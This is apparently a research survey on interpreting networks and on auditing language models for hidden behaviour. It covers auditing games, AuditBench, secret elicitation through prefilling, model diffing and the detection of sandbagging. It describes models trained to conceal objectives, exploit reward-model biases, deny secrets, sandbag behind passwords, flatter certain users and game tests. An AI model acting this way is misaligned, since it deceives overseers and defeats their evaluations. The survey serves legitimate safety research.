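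Each of these proofs covers one task, and somebody had to write it by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single list of features. The method gives meaningful bounds for single layers of a language model with 33 million weights, but not for the whole model. If the description of one layer is off by ε, the next layer can magnify the error to as much as K·ε, where K is the most that the layer can magnify any difference, and then adds an error of its own. With K = 2, an error in the first layer could be about 1,000 times as large ten layers later.

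One can still prove narrow claims about larger models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) used an automatic solver to verify a circuit for closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. The guarantee covers 1,280 prompts and applies to a modified model in which short programs replace the circuit's attention heads.

### Networks that resist with 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works on estimates instead of proofs. An estimate can assume, without proof, that the parts of a network that look like random noise are random. ARC published *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. The best-studied ones are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

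ARC tests an explanation by whether it leads to a good estimate of the network's accuracy. The estimate must come from reasoning about the weights, and ARC compares it with an estimate from sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. Both methods get the same amount of computation, and the better method is the one with the smaller average squared error.

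Sampling is hard to beat as a way to estimate a network's accuracy. The network with 432 weights is right 95.3% of the time, so testing it on 10,000 random inputs estimates its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points (√(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000) ≈ 0.002). Each input takes roughly 3,000 multiplications, so the whole test takes about 30 million, which a laptop can do in well under a second. To match sampling, an explanation has to give an equally accurate estimate with the same 30 million multiplications.

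| Hidden units | Length of list | Weights | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

The smallest network is made of a few linear pieces, and ARC checked them one by one. With a handful of operations, ARC estimated the network's error rate at about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise.

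ARC also has a stricter test called surprise accounting, which adds up the coincidences that an explanation notes but doesn't explain. For the smallest network, these total 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that agree to within 1 part in 2,048. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training put into it, and it seems plausible that this network passes. An explanation that goes through the pieces one by one would fail this test in a deeper network, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth.

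ARC made some progress on the network with 432 weights. Five of its 16 hidden units keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one recent number. This idea was enough for the researchers to build their own network with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy. But most of the original network's other 11 units have dense connections that the researchers couldn't interpret, and they had no way to track the errors in their approximations. They would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network.

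One reader who took up the challenge, in *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, found a formula that fits the activity of a few units very well (R² = 0.992), but had not looked at ten of the others. Another described how the units' joint activity follows a spiral over time, which the output weights translate into a position in the list. A commenter asked whether this could be used to estimate accuracy, and the second reader replied with an analysis of which units are on and off at each step, but no estimate yet. When ARC later announced an estimation contest, it still described trained networks as hard "even for tiny models".

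### Where reading the weights beats running the network

The contest is about networks with random weights, where ARC has had more success. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them. The method starts with the average and spread of the inputs, then works out how each layer changes these and how the units' activations vary together. More precise versions also track how far the activations depart from a bell curve, which takes more computation.

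The result is probably the best measurement of how much extra computation improves estimates made from weights alone. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the weights-based method beat sampling at computation budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same error. In theory, both methods need four times the computation to halve the error, but for wide enough networks the weights-based method needs much less computation to reach the same error.

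The advantage is greater for rare events. Someone who draws N samples will probably never see an event with a probability far below 1/N. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much computation as drawing N samples. An inspector looking for a rare hidden behaviour would want such estimates, but the method depends on the weights being random. Training creates specific departures from the bell curve, and nobody yet knows how to find the ones that matter.

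Depth is also a problem. The contest's first round used networks with 32 layers. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey from August 2026, reports that the best published entries relied on sampling. A simple method that tracks only averages and spreads had a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling, and a larger budget didn't lower it. The contest's leaders did far better than any published method, but they haven't explained how.

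### Hours of human work

Human effort is harder to count, and researchers seldom report it. The best-known figures come from Anthropic's circuit-tracing research of March 2025. The researchers used a kind of transcoder to approximate parts of a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and graphed which features influenced which others on a given prompt. They got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours, and even a successful explanation covered only part of the computation.

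If each attempt takes three hours and failures take as long as successes, each explained prompt takes 12 hours. At that rate, one person would need about six working years to explain 1,000 prompts. The networks that Gao and colleagues trained to be legible weren't much faster to explain, at about a day for each of three simple circuits.

Language models have since taken over some of this work, such as finding copying heads, translating a constructed network into code and describing activations in words. This makes candidate explanations easier to produce. But none of the studies behind these examples repeated the 2025 measurement, so they don't show whether researchers can now explain a larger share of prompts.

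### Choosing what to understand

People who reverse-engineer software face a similar problem, since a compiled program can contain hundreds of megabytes of machine instructions. They almost always start with a specific question, guess which part of the program is responsible, and study only that part closely. For instance, to find out how a program checks serial numbers, they can enter a wrong number and trace the error message back to the code that displayed it. They also start with automatic tools, developed over decades, that turn the machine instructions into something more like ordinary code.

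An inspector of a neural network can also pick a question and ignore the rest, but it is harder to know where to start. An analyst of a program can start from the standard functions it has to use to display a message or read a file. A network has few such starting points beyond its input and output. Its parts also aren't as separate as a program's functions usually are, so it is harder to be sure that the ignored part doesn't matter.

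Researchers have measured how much effort it takes to undo different kinds of obfuscation in software, but there are few such measurements for neural networks. For Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding*, researchers used a tool called Tigress to disguise a small password-checking program in 21 ways. In April 2026, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the password from each version without running the program. Two of the runs crashed.

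| Disguise | Solved | Cost of each solved case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 1 | $0.43 |
| One transformation | 4 of 6 | $0.47 to $6.00 |
| Two transformations | 3 of 6 | $1.08 to $3.85 |
| Heavy combinations | 0 of 7 | none solved |

Every version does the same thing, so the differences in cost come from the disguise. Some disguises added almost nothing to the cost, while others multiplied it by 14. When the researchers strengthened six of the disguises that Opus had beaten, Opus beat all six again, at up to 4.5 times the cost.

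The failures are weaker evidence about what is possible, because a supervising model stopped most of those attempts when it flagged Opus as repeating itself without making progress. Failed attempts cost $4.83 on average, twice as much as successful ones. Elastic's researchers think Opus could have solved some of these cases with more money and a little guidance, but that would still be too expensive for someone with thousands of programs to check.

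### The shape of the curve

Sampling gives steady but diminishing returns, since each halving of the error takes four times the work. Compact proofs seem to give similar returns as they get longer. In both cases the method is known in advance and only the amount of computation changes.

When the method has to be discovered, effort often seems to yield little until someone has the right idea. The solver of the Jane Street puzzle worked for days before he recognised the hash function. The weights of the network that adds on a circle look like noise until a Fourier transform reveals a handful of prominent frequencies. Such stories may exaggerate the role of insight, because people tell them about successes and because the earlier work may have helped produce the insight. Progress also depends on how it is measured. ARC has explained about a third of the units in the network with 432 weights,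 but it does not yet have a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy, which is its own standard for success.

Extra computation can also stop helping because the method leaves out something essential. This happened with the contest entry that tracked only averages and spreads. Testing the three-unit network g on random inputs between −10 and 10 has the same problem, since no number of tests would show what g does above 100.

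Nobody knows which of these shapes describes the inspection of a large language model. Finding out would require planting known facts in such a model, giving the same inspector, say, one, ten and a hundred hours, and plotting the results. The agent benchmarks of late 2026 come closest, but WEBench and OpenWSP gave each agent only one try at each task, so they don't show how agents would have done with ten times the budget.

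In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director argues that every behaviour of a network probably has an explanation, and hopes that finding it won't be much harder than finding the behaviour by training. If so, a company that can afford to train a model could also afford to explain it. ARC is betting on this, though the director puts the chance at less than 50%. The history of mathematics is somewhat encouraging, because people have usually managed to explain the patterns they found. The network with 432 weights is evidence against it, since training it must have taken very little computation and nobody has yet managed to explain it. But people did most of the work on that network by hand, and ARC hopes to automate the search for explanations as training automated the search for weights.

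## Does having the weights reveal more than testing from outside?

Having the weights sometimes reveals more than testing from outside, but less often than one might expect. Someone who holds the weights can do everything an outside tester can, so the weights reveal more only if the extra methods they allow find something that good prompting misses. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which they train a secret into a language model and ask auditors with different kinds of access to find it. In most of these games, clever prompting has done about as well as tools that examine the model's internals. The weights have helped most when auditors could compare the model with an earlier version or train it further. Even the auditors who had the weights ran or modified the model instead of reading the weights directly.

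### The dispute over access

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search efficiently for inputs that make the model fail, and can fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that the developer suppressed but didn't remove.

Casper and colleagues also describe an auditor who worries that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. A black-box tester can only compare many answers. A white-box auditor can train a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do this, the model has no information on which to base the tailoring. In practice, an auditor can try only a few classifiers, and if those fail, another might still succeed.

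*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Queries show how the system behaves, work regardless of what is inside it, and carry less risk than sharing the weights. To reduce that risk of sharing, Casper and colleagues propose an interface that lets auditors run white-box methods without being able to copy the weights.

Outsiders can also get some of the benefits of white-box access to a closed model by working on open ones. Gradient searches on open models produced several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2, because the inputs they found also worked on the closed models.

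### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known auditing game is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

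The three successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The data included documents that described the reward models' biases, so a team could read about those biases by searching for the right words. The game therefore doesn't show whether the teams succeeded because of the weights or the data, and one team's failure is weak evidence about black-box testing.

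### Secrets that models deny having

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, gave auditors no training data, which makes for a cleaner comparison. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying any knowledge of it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it.
- One follows an encoded instruction in its prompt.
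- One answers as if it knows the user's gender.

The auditor was a small language model, which the researchers told what kind of secret to look for.

One black-box method, prefilling, starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. Another has the model write the user's next message, because the model was trained to keep its secret mostly in its own replies. The white-box methods included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of a middle layer to see which words the model would predict from them.

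When the auditor asked directly about the secret, the two black-box methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The white-box methods also beat reading the replies alone, but by less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and the activations may then contain no trace of it. White-box methods did better on ordinary prompts, where the model had to use what it knew. The same information taken from the model before it was trained on the secret gave almost no benefit, so the tools were detecting the secret itself.

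Almost no method worked on direct questions about the secret word. White-box methods had looked very effective on that model in an earlier draft, but Cywiński and colleagues found that this was because they had trained it only on conversations related to the secret, which left unrealistically strong traces in its activations. They then retrained it with ten times as many unrelated conversations.

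Prefilling and having the model write the user's message count as black-box methods because they involve only text. Many chat services don't allow them, but anyone with the weights can use both. Part of the value of having the weights is therefore being able to query the model without restrictions.

### AuditBench

AuditBench compares many auditing tools on the same models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing a model with that behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method that trains on replies that reveal nothing or a stronger one, called KTO, that also penalizes replies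 that confess. The 14 behaviours, with two methods at each stage, give 56 models.

The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the true behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool | Kind | Success rate |
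|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatically generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with automatically generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatically generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with prompts written by the agent | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

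The three best tools were all black-box, but they worked well only when a second language model generated many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the model was trained. The easiest models had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. The agent's success rate on these averaged 51.3% across tools. The five white-box tools raised it from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, while raw text continuation reached 86.6%, probably because it led the models to reproduce something like the documents they had learned from. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. On models with the stronger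 training, white-box tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate.

For single behaviours, the choice of tool could matter a lot. One model criticised AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoder features about regulation pointed it in the right direction in eight runs. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did so in 14, but two black-box tools did so in 15.

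Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped find this. Making the model write the user's messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour. The invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but didn't help the agent find the behaviour. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

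One reason is that the agent didn't use its tools enough. In two thirds of the runs where it had a tool for continuing raw text, it never used it. Other tools distracted the agent. One was steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations as it writes, in this case the average difference between activations on honest and dishonest text. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

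The agent also missed what the evidence meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles.

A more capable agent might use the tools better, so these success rates partly reflect Claude Haiku's ability. Some behaviours may also have been hard to find because the models rarely showed them. AuditBench includes versions of its models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports checking 13 of these and finding that only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did.

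### Better white-box tools

Improving a steering tool can make it much more effective. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new honesty-steering tool that uses better data to find the honest direction and a better method to apply it. On the AuditBench models trained on documents, the agent found the hidden behaviour in about 83–91% of cases with this tool, compared with 35–39% with the original steering tool and 42–44% with no tool. The best black-box tool did roughly as well, reaching 83–87% on the same models. The experiment left out the models trained on conversations, which are harder.

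Goel and colleagues' adapter made models describe their own fine-tuning but failed on unfamiliar kinds. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method with larger models, a much wider variety of planted behaviours, and a second round of training that rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. Using the adapter requires adding it to the model's weights, which an outside tester can't do.

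An agent with the new adapter succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 44% for the best earlier white-box tool and 53% for the best earlier tool of any kind. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for raw text continuation, which would reduce the adapter's lead to one point.

The adapter also worked on some models from other studies. A replication of the model with the hidden objective admitted to 16 of its 52 planted biases with the adapter and two without it. But it never stated the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from reward models. Nine other models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, seven of them disclosed at least once that they complied with harmful requests, but none of the nine mentioned the cipher.

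The main weakness is false alarms. A model with none of the behaviours the adapter learned to report often describes one of them anyway, so an auditor who doesn't know whether there is anything to find can't assume such a description is true. Activation oracles have a similar problem. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list hallucination and vagueness among the oracles' main faults, and they only marginally improved what the oracles could do.

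### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The clearest advantage over black-box testing comes from a method that also needs the model as it was before fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

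δⱼ = average over all texts of (activations of the fine-tuned model − activations of the original model)

at the middle layer. The texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so one might expect δⱼ to look like noise. But when they translated it into words, they got "cat" and "kitty" for a model that had learned to love cats, and "Culinary" for one trained on false facts about baking. They also added a multiple of δⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. The cat model then offered a "cozy cat coffee" when they asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

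Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned on. A second language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general topic, and higher grades required details.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or better | Grade 4 or better |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
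| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Fifty questions therefore revealed much less than a single examination of the difference. The exception was a group of models that played a guessing game with a secret word. Their answers openly mentioned the game, so the black-box agent did very well.

The method works because the training data was so uniform. If every example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by always predicting text about cakes, even at the start of an unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations along δⱼ with those of the original model. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

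Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakens the traces. One ordinary document for every ten about the false facts made them much fainter. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Some models also learned the false facts less well, so the traces may be weaker partly because there was less to find. General chat training, which uses varied data, left almost no readable trace. The 91% figure therefore applies to models with narrow and uniform fine-tuning.

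Researchers can also compare two models from outside by giving both the same prompts and looking for consistent differences in their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used 1,000 real user prompts to test two ways of doing this. A language model that summarised the differences did about as well as a method that ran the answers through a sparse autoencoder. Both methods noticed that one model gave harmful advice, but missed that another assumed its user was a woman, because this never showed in its answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. Auditors in the study by Cywiński and colleagues did find an assumption of this kind, but they knew the secret was the user's gender.

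### Hidden underperformance

A model may perform worse on a test than it is able to, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging.

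Two of the five models had been made to underperform. Cedar, a model with 70 billion weights, imitated a model with 8 billion unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and only if the list of available tools was indented by four spaces instead of two. The red team gave two of the other three models odd behaviors to attract suspicion.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours and could use prompts, transcripts and activations. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

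| Model | Truth | Belief in sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, switches between languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Its percentages are probably exaggerated, because to win it had to give at least 90% to a sandbagger and at most 50% to a model that wasn't sandbagging. Still, after the first phase it wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

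Reading transcripts and trying different prompts misled the blue team the most, because Cedar's mistakes looked just like those of the weaker model the red team had trained it to copy. The white-box evidence was better. The blue team had trained probes, simple classifiers that score activations as honest or deceptive, and these gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tasks. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, so the team didn't rely on them. After the game, Taylor and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders and adding noise to the weights, but neither would clearly have changed the outcome.

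The blue team's most effective method was to fine-tune a model on one correct solution to a task and measure how much its score rose. Cedar improved strongly, which let the team identify it correctly. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking tasks, where Taylor and colleagues later found that it raised the score by about 35 percentage points. But innocent models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten points on difficult science questions, and the team kept wrongly accusing it.

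Removing the sandbagging was therefore easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do can train it briefly and test it again, and may not need to know whether it was hiding anything. The training requires a correct solution for the model to learn from, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms strategically might resist it better than these models did.

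Introspection adapters later gave weak evidence of sandbagging in the same two models. With the adapter, these models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The adapter didn't identify which tasks were affected.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

White-box tools have done worse on behaviour that arose by itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of odd responses to mostly real user prompts and edited the prompts to test what caused them. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 answers because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it misstated the range in only one of 30.

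They then showed the original conversation and a proposed edit to another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also use sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings didn't change the result.

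The tools' output usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. The natural language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement of the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues did not let Opus change activations, since that would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result therefore applies only to reading activations. An auditor who wants to know why a model gave some answer will usually learn more by changing the prompt and asking again, which doesn't require the weights.

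How the test models were trained may partly explain the contrast with earlier games. Narrow fine-tuning can make a secret unrealistically easy to read, but it can also make it harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared 19 models with planted habits and found that the logit lens revealed the habit better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

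Developers can also change activations in their own audits. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes weakening internal patterns linked to recognising a test, after which the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Black-box testers would struggle to do the same, because they can't easily stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. Outside auditors generally get only black-box access to unreleased models, as Cywiński and colleagues pointed out in 2025, so this kind of check is mostly left to the developers.

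### Which questions the weights help with

The best evidence that having the weights reveals more comes from tests of what a model learned from narrow fine-tuning, when the auditor also has the earlier version. In these tests, an agent with white-box access beat a black-box agent that could ask ten times as many questions. Having the weights also lets an auditor train the model to find out what it can do, but a developer could offer fine-tuning without sharing the weights. So far, good prompting has matched the best white-box tools at finding habits that show up in conversation.

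These games are weak evidence about behaviour that almost never appears. Researchers can score the auditors only if the model demonstrably has the planted secret, so they mostly choose behaviour that the right prompts bring out fairly often, which favours black-box testing. The weights should matter most for behaviour with a rare trigger, such as that of g's third unit. OpenWSP's agents did name the triggers of planted backdoors, but it isn't clear how much the weights contributed.

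## How can one tell whether an inspection was any good?

One can usually tell only indirectly. Researchers can score an auditing game because they planted the secret themselves, but with a real model they have no known answer to compare against. The best available check is to try the same method on networks with known secrets and on networks with nothing to find. Neither test shows how well the method worked on the network in question.

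### Substitutes for ground truth

The most common substitute for a ground truth is a behaviour that researchers deliberately plant in the model. This tests the whole inspection, including the inspector's judgement, but only on the kinds of hidden behaviour that researchers know how to plant. They usually plant one by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, whereas a behaviour that arises in ordinary training develops from far more varied data, alongside everything else the model learns.

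Nobody knows how closely planted secrets resemble the habits that a network picks up in training without anyone planting them. The clear traces that Minder and colleagues found suggest that planted secrets are often too easy to find, while training a model not to confess may make others too hard to find. Some tools failed on the unplanted behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues studied, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the task was to explain an odd answer, not to find a secret. A better test would use unplanted habits that someone later discovered by other means, though it would still leave out those that nobody has discovered.

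Compiled and constructed networks come with a complete answer key, but they are much tidier than trained ones. The artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues used to test sparse autoencoders are messier, since they contain superposition by design. But each feature in them appears independently of the others, whereas in real text a French word usually comes with more French words. Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding such correlations would only make the task harder. If so, a tool's failure on the artificial data is more informative than a success would be.

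An inspector can also make a prediction and check it, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted that their model would fail on long nested lists. This works on any network, but a wrong account can predict very well on the inputs tested. Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, tried to recover the weights of a network with 512 hidden units that recognises handwritten digits. They trained larger networks to imitate its outputs on 60,000 images of digits, then merged the duplicate units. The mean squared error was about 0.0001 on those images but about 5 on pictures of clothing, and most of the recovered weights were wrong. The digit images varied too little to determine the network's roughly 407,000 weights. The researchers then added two sets of altered copies, one with every pixel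 brightened and one with every pixel darkened, by random amounts, and recovered the weights almost perfectly. Copies that mixed brightened and darkened pixels in the same image didn't help.

Proofs avoid this problem because they cover every input, including those nobody tested. But a proof guarantees only the property it states, and so far researchers have proofs only for tiny networks or very narrow claims.

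### When several explanations fit

The logical function XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Here is a network that computes it in two ways and averages the results:

½·[ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)] + ½·[ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)]

The first bracket checks for "a but not b" and "b but not a". The second adds the inputs and subtracts 2 if both are 1. When each input is 0 or 1, either bracket gives the right answer by itself. If any output above ¼ counts as a yes, an inspector can delete either half of the network and still get every answer right. An inspector who deletes one half might therefore conclude that the network uses the method in the other half.

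*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, because the network contains several mechanisms that would each be enough. It separates this from underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to decide between explanations, as with the 60,000 images of digits. More targeted experiments on the network help with overdetermination, and a stricter limit on what counts as an explanation helps with underspecification.

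Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations fit a network they had trained to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR correctly when the rest of the network is deleted. They then searched for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with its activations, and found about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

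They also searched in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for units that carry out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Other small networks gave similar results. None had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, up to four, so training a network on more tasks may reduce the number of alternative readings. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working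 circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem. XOR has just four basic inputs, and a circuit only had to give the right answers, which is easier than matching the network's exact outputs. Two circuits also count as different if one has an extra connection. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

They also ask whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be happy with any explanation that works. For an inspector, the choice matters if the explanations disagree on inputs that nobody has tried. "It computes |x|" and "it computes g" fit equally well on inputs from −10 to 10, but they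 differ outside that range, where the backdoor is.

### Two accounts of the same network

Researchers had such a dispute over networks that combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, one for each order the cards can end up in, and doing two shuffles in a row has the same effect as a single shuffle. Mathematicians call combining shuffles in this way multiplication, and they call the set of shuffles a group. The networks have one hidden layer and learn to output the combined shuffle for each of the 14,400 pairs.

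Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, and that multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The ReLU units do the multiplication, and the output weights pick the shuffle whose matrix matches the product. The network that adds on a circle is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. The patterns they predicted explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. Deleting what their account treats as noise did not worsen the results and often improved them.

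Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task with the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. In their account, each unit sorts the shuffles into classes called cosets. Suppose a unit tracks whether the card in position 1 ends up in position 5. The first shuffle moves this card to some position m, and the second shuffle moves the card in some position n to position 5. The card from position 1 therefore ends up in position 5 exactly when m = n. The network gives the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the unit receives the value of n minus the value of m, which is zero only when the positions match. The ReLU sets negative results to zero, so a second unit with reversed signs is needed to detect them. With five cards and five positions, there are 25 facts about whether a given card ends up in a given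 position, and together they determine the combined shuffle.

Both groups backed their accounts with experiments. Stander and colleagues took the disagreement as a sign that it is hard to be confident in any interpretation, even for a task this simple and well understood.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then tried to turn the explanations into compact proofs in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). They trained 100 networks on the task and, for each one, used an explanation to build an idealized copy that follows the explanation exactly. Suppose the copy always scores the right answer at least 10 points above any other. If the real network's scores provably differ from the copy's by too little to close that gap, the real network must be right too. The proved accuracy is the share of pairs for which this argument works.

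The coset account gave a proved lower bound of 0% on every network's accuracy, although the networks were right on nearly every pair. The matrix account didn't yield a useful bound either, because it doesn't explain how the ReLU units carry out the multiplication. Wu and colleagues then developed a third account, which also describes how the units fit together. They used it to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to check every pair. They proved nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which deviate from the new account, for instance by lacking some of the units it requires.

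Wu and colleagues found both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern in every network they examined. The two earlier groups had described single units correctly, but neither had fully explained how the units work together.

The experiments that seemed to support the coset account turned out to be weak evidence for it. Stander and colleagues had changed the network in various ways and found the results consistent with their account. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the numbers modulo 53 can't be divided into cosets in any useful way, so these networks can't be using the coset method.

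| Change to the network | Accuracy, shuffles | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
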